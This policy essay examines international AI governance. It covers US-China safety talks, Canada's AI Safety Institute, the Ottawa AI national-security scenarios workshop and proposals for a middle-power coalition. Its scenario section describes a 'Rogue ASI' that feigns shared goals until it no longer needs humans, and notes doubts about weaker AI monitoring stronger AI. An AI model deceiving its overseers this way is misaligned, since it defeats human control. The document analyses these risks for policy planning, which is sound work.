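The United States and China have found safety easier to discuss. At a September summit in Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. In its official account, China promised closer coordination and AI that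 is "always under human control".

US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific commitment, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. In the same interview, he said American companies had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

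Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, called that commitment the "lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. She expects more from self-interest than from any top-down accord, and thinks researchers and companies could share safety information without a treaty. Some evidence supports this. Tencent recently published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including tests by outside evaluators, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of one of its models. These steps resemble the outside testing in tier two, but they don't replace tiers three and four, which would require a company to give up a model it wanted to build, even if a competitor might build it.

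Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, with a tariff truce still to settle.

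## Scenario planning with the Canadian government and the case for middle powers

A treaty would take years, and Cass-Beggs also had advice on what Canada could do sooner. In April 2024 the federal budget set aside C$2.4 billion for AI, including C$2 billion for computing capacity and C$50 million, about 2 percent, for a new AI Safety Institute. In *A Welcome Voice for Canada on the Future of AI*, Cass-Beggs (2024) urged the government to set up the institute as soon as possible, partly to help Canada prepare to lead the G7 in 2025.

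He argued that governments did not know how severe the dangers were or how to respond, and that the institute could work on both questions. His eight design principles included scientific independence, a narrow research agenda, close contact with national security officials and privileged access to Canadian computing power. He also wanted a second body, inside government, to turn the institute's findings into policy. Without one, researchers might identify a danger that no department was responsible for addressing.

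The government launched the institute on 12 November 2024. A month later, in *Initial Takeaways from the Canadian AI Safety Institute Launch*, da Mota and Cass-Beggs (2024) welcomed it but asked whether it would prioritize the most serious global risks. Their doubt was reasonable because the institute had a small budget and had to study AI-generated content as well as dangerous systems. They also wanted some of its budget to fund governance research, such as who should decide whether a dangerous system may be built. They did not return to the idea of a counterpart body in government.

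They gave an economic reason for Canada to specialise in safety. The next generation of general-purpose AI might cost tens of billions of dollars to develop, so Canada would probably not produce the next OpenAI or Anthropic. It could do better by developing smaller, more reliable systems and methods for testing and verifying systems built by others.

### The Ottawa workshop

On 26 March 2025, CIGI and the Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day scenarios workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Staff from Policy Horizons, Cass-Beggs's former employer, ran two of the breakout groups.

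In 2026, Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in *AI National Security Scenarios*. By then da Mota had left CIGI. He is now a research director for emerging technology and national security at the Canadian SHIELD Institute, according to Policy Forum Politique (2026).

The organisers described the scenarios in a background paper, which they sent to participants beforehand. The main text of the 2026 report is adapted from that paper, and an appendix summarises what participants said on the day. Participants could comment on a draft, but the report does not commit them, their employers or the Canadian government to its conclusions.

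The scenarios combine three uncertainties. The first is how quickly AI gains capabilities, for which Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out five trajectories to 2030:

- **Stall:** AI is barely more capable than it is today.
- **Plateau:** AI outperforms people on many tasks, but progress then slows because of a technical bottleneck or a policy decision.
- **Fast:** Progress continues, and AI is on course to surpass people at everything in the following years or decades.
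- **Accelerating:** AI increasingly automates AI research, and AGI arrives by 2030.
- **Exponential:** Many copies of an AGI work in parallel and soon produce ASI.

The second uncertainty is controllability, or how reliably people can make AI do what they intend. According to the paper, control methods were not on track to be ready before AGI. One approach uses weaker, trusted AI systems to check stronger ones, but some experts doubt that a lesser intelligence could ever reliably control a vastly greater one.

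The third is the number of leading developers and the distance between them. If companies publish their models or thieves steal them, many developers can stay close to the front. If one developer automates its own research first, it may leave everyone else behind.

With five trajectories, two levels of control and three possible numbers of developers (many, two or one), there are 30 combinations. The workshop used five scenarios:

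| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Human control | Leading developers | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Slightly better than in 2026 | High | Many | Misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Precarious Precipice | Short of AGI but still improving | Mostly high | Many | Systemic failures and a gradual loss of human influence |
| Hypercompetition | ASI | High | Two or more | War between the powers that have ASI |
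| Hyperpower | ASI | High | One | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | ASI | Low | One or more | Human extinction |

The authors favoured extreme scenarios because they thought governments neglected them. Hypercompetition has two versions, one between five companies and one between the American and Chinese governments. In Rogue ASI, reckless developers overtake cautious ones, and the resulting system pretends to share human goals until it no longer needs people. The authors suggested emergency plans for that case, such as destroying a data centre or shutting down the internet, but considered prevention far safer.

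Hypercompetition and Hyperpower both assume that people can control ASI, which the authors thought highly unlikely by 2030. They included these scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on them. This was a good use of scenario planning, since it showed that governments would still face the risk of war or tyranny even if the control problem were solved.

The omission of AGI is harder to defend. Cass-Beggs and da Mota left it out because they expected the AGI stage to be brief. They thought that once developers had one human-level system, they could run many fast copies of it and reach ASI almost at once. But copies of a researcher would still have to wait for experiments, chips and electricity. Participants in one of the Hyperpower groups named energy and supply chains as limits on ASI. If such limits delayed ASI for several years, governments would have to deal with AGI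 in the meantime, and the workshop had no scenario for that.

### One scenario in detail

Precarious Precipice assumes that AI keeps improving at about the same rate as from 2022 to 2026. By 2030, AI agents can complete coding and engineering tasks that would take an expert several hours or days. Millions of humanoid robots work in factories and specialised jobs. These systems still lack a few abilities needed for AGI, and experts disagree about whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

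The economy grows quickly but unevenly. Companies that adopt AI early overtake their rivals and move into other industries, while many workers in the most exposed occupations lose their jobs. Some countries also overtake others, because those with more chips, energy and talent can adopt AI faster.

A country that adopts too little AI then falls behind economically and militarily, while one that adopts too much comes to depend on AI agents that may interact in unforeseen ways. Its people may also gradually lose their say in economic and political decisions, even if each system does what its user wants. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argued that no country could keep to a sensible middle course alone, because its competitors would gain by going further.

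Their policy response therefore relies on cooperation. Countries would agree on reliability standards for AI in critical sectors and, if necessary, on limits to adoption. They would also monitor AI research for signs of a sudden jump to AGI and build the means to slow or pause it.

The case for joint limits is stronger for harms that countries have less reason to prevent on their own. If a country puts unreliable AI in charge of its power grid, the blackout hurts that country first, so it already has a reason to be careful. But with a gradual loss of human influence, the gains from automation come early and the costs come late, so competition could push every government to automate more than it would have chosen to.

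### Progress since the workshop

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a useful check on the trajectories, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The paper measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. In the month of the Ottawa workshop, the longest horizon was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. METR found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

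In software, AI has already reached roughly the level that Precarious Precipice assumed for 2030, though it completes the longest tasks only half the time. Cass-Beggs and da Mota also described a route to automated AI research in which systems would first do tasks that take an engineer an hour, then tasks that take a day or more, and finally everything a top researcher can do. By METR's measure, public models went from the first stage to the second in the 20 months to November 2026, although METR used harder tasks for the later figure.

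This is strong evidence against Stall for the period so far, and there is no sign yet of Plateau. Fast and Accelerating are harder to tell apart. The trajectories are curves without units, so no measurement can place the world exactly on one of them. METR's tasks are also largely software tasks, whereas AGI would have to match people in most or all cognitive work. But AI research is largely software work too, and the feedback loop behind the two fastest trajectories would begin there.

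### What the authors and participants recommended

The authors' main conclusion was that governments should start preparing now for every scenario, including AGI or ASI within five years. They argued that even a 5 percent chance would justify this, given the stakes. Some of their suggested policies, such as better defences against cyberattacks, were "no regrets" actions that would help in most futures. The others, such as an agreement that could enforce a moratorium on ASI, were "necessary bets" that would prevent the worst outcome in a particular future.

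The usual approach is to carry out the first group and only prepare the second. Cass-Beggs and da Mota thought it might be necessary to implement both as soon as possible, and called the costs "relatively modest" compared with the stakes. That is plausible for incident reporting or emergency planning, but some of the bets conflict, so a government can draft them all but cannot fully carry them all out. The bet for AI Stall is to remove regulations that slow adoption, while for Precarious Precipice, governments may have to limit adoption across society.

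According to the executive summary, the workshop's participants made several further recommendations. The most far-reaching is that nobody should develop AGI or ASI until a "legitimate and qualified" process has found the global risk tolerable. Scientists would estimate the risk, and citizens would have a say in how much was acceptable. In their own list, the authors more cautiously call for the ability to prevent ASI "if necessary" until there is enough evidence that people can control it.

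Cass-Beggs's own position is close to the participants' version. The fourth tier of his 2024 treaty proposal would ban systems that pose an unacceptable risk in much the same way, and he has since argued publicly for holding back ASI.

The participants disagreed on some points. One compared ASI with nuclear weapons and predicted that "mutual disarmament will not happen". Some of those who discussed China having sole control of ASI called it "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and several regarded the United States as a safer owner because it was Canada's ally. Others wanted an aviation-style incident reporting system, protection for whistleblowers and a government office dedicated to AI. Several noted that this was the first time people from such different fields had discussed these questions together.

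Cass-Beggs and da Mota were less willing to trust an ally. They argued that even an established democracy might not be able to restrain a leader who controlled both the army and an ASI. Its citizens might be safer if rival military powers controlled the ASI jointly, because each could threaten to retaliate if another tried to seize it. This partly addresses the objection that whoever controlled the joint laboratory in the 2024 proposal could dominate everyone else.

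This answer is incomplete because whoever controls an ASI in the same scenario has "effective omnipotence" over everyone who does not. If one member seized the system, the others' threats would be worthless, so the arrangement would have to detect and stop an attempt before it succeeded.

### A coalition that others could join

Cass-Beggs argued for limits on ASI at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In an interview reported by The Tribune, he said the whole world might have an interest in waiting until ASI could be controlled, while other AI could continue, with its benefits for medicine, prosperity and green technology. He thought India could help bring countries together. Republic World's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quoted him the same day as saying that AGI and ASI were what the companies were "actually aiming for", and that the world was least ready for them.

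He made the case for a coalition in a Toronto talk after the scenarios report came out. Trajectory Labs' announcement of the talk, *International Coalition on Superintelligence Risks*, sets out his reasoning. Companies in the United States or China will probably build the most powerful systems, so Canada and most other countries have no direct influence over the developments that may affect them most. Most informed estimates put AI capable of threatening human survival 2 to 10 years away. Middle powers, meaning countries with diplomatic weight but no leading AI developers, should therefore start working now with each other and anyone else who is willing.

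Others in Canada had similar ideas. AI policy specialists met at the British High Commission in Ottawa in June 2026, and some wanted Canada to lead a group of middle powers, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* (2026). Some of them doubted that Washington was acting in good faith. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, has also won support from members of several parties and from senators for a statement urging Canada to negotiate an international ban.

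A coalition without the United States and China would bind almost none of the projects it worried about. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, argued in March that the two countries put national advantage ahead of cooperation, making coordination "close to impossible". In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommended that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails against losing control of AI, but added that Britain needs support from Washington and Beijing.

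Cass-Beggs accepts most of this. He and da Mota wrote that avoiding the worst dangers would probably require cooperation from every government with authority over the most advanced AI companies. But they argued that if the AI powers are unwilling to cooperate now, other governments can lay the foundations for agreements that those powers could join later. They also expected politics to change suddenly, as it did after the 2008 financial crisis, the outbreak of COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Chatham House's March advice overlapped with theirs in urging states to prepare for an AI crisis and for coordination in its aftermath.

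The 1997 treaty banning landmines offers middle powers only limited encouragement. Canada led the negotiations, and the treaty took effect even though the United States and China have never joined. It could still protect people in the countries that signed it. An agreement on ASI would protect its members much less, because one uncontrolled system built outside the coalition could endanger everyone. The best test of a middle-power coalition is therefore whether it makes a later agreement with the AI powers easier.

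It could do some useful work in the meantime. *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* (Bello, 2026) suggests that Canada and the European Union use their Montreal summit to demand information about the most capable models, which companies often have not released. This would not stop a dangerous project, but governments that knew about such models would have more time to respond. Members could also test ways to verify an agreement, which a later treaty would need.

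There are competing ideas about what middle powers should do. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) want them to concentrate on adapting advanced AI to their governments and economies, a race they think middle powers could lead. This is compatible with Cass-Beggs's plan, which includes promoting adoption. A proposal published by Forethought, a research organisation, conflicts with his plan more directly. Its author expects American companies to develop superintelligence and wants middle powers to use the US government's need for their help against China as leverage.

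The choice between bargaining and restraint depends largely on whether people can control ASI. If they can, a country that helped the winner might secure a share of the wealth and some protection. If they can't, there would be nothing worth sharing, and the country would have increased the danger to itself by helping one side move faster. Bargaining also requires something to offer. The proposal lists Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, but not Canada, as places with influence over AI.

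The Canadian government has so far put economic growth first. Its national strategy, *AI for All*, came out on 4 June 2026, more than a year after the Privy Council Office co-hosted the workshop. In the CIGI commentary *Canada's AI Strategy Is Missing a Foreign Policy*, Marijan argued that the government had largely overlooked international and security questions. Policy Forum Politique's *What security benefits or risks should the Government of Canada consider*, to which da Mota contributed, likewise says the strategy does not address security or military matters. Officials may be using the scenarios in classified work, but the public strategy gives little sign that the workshop changed the government's priorities.
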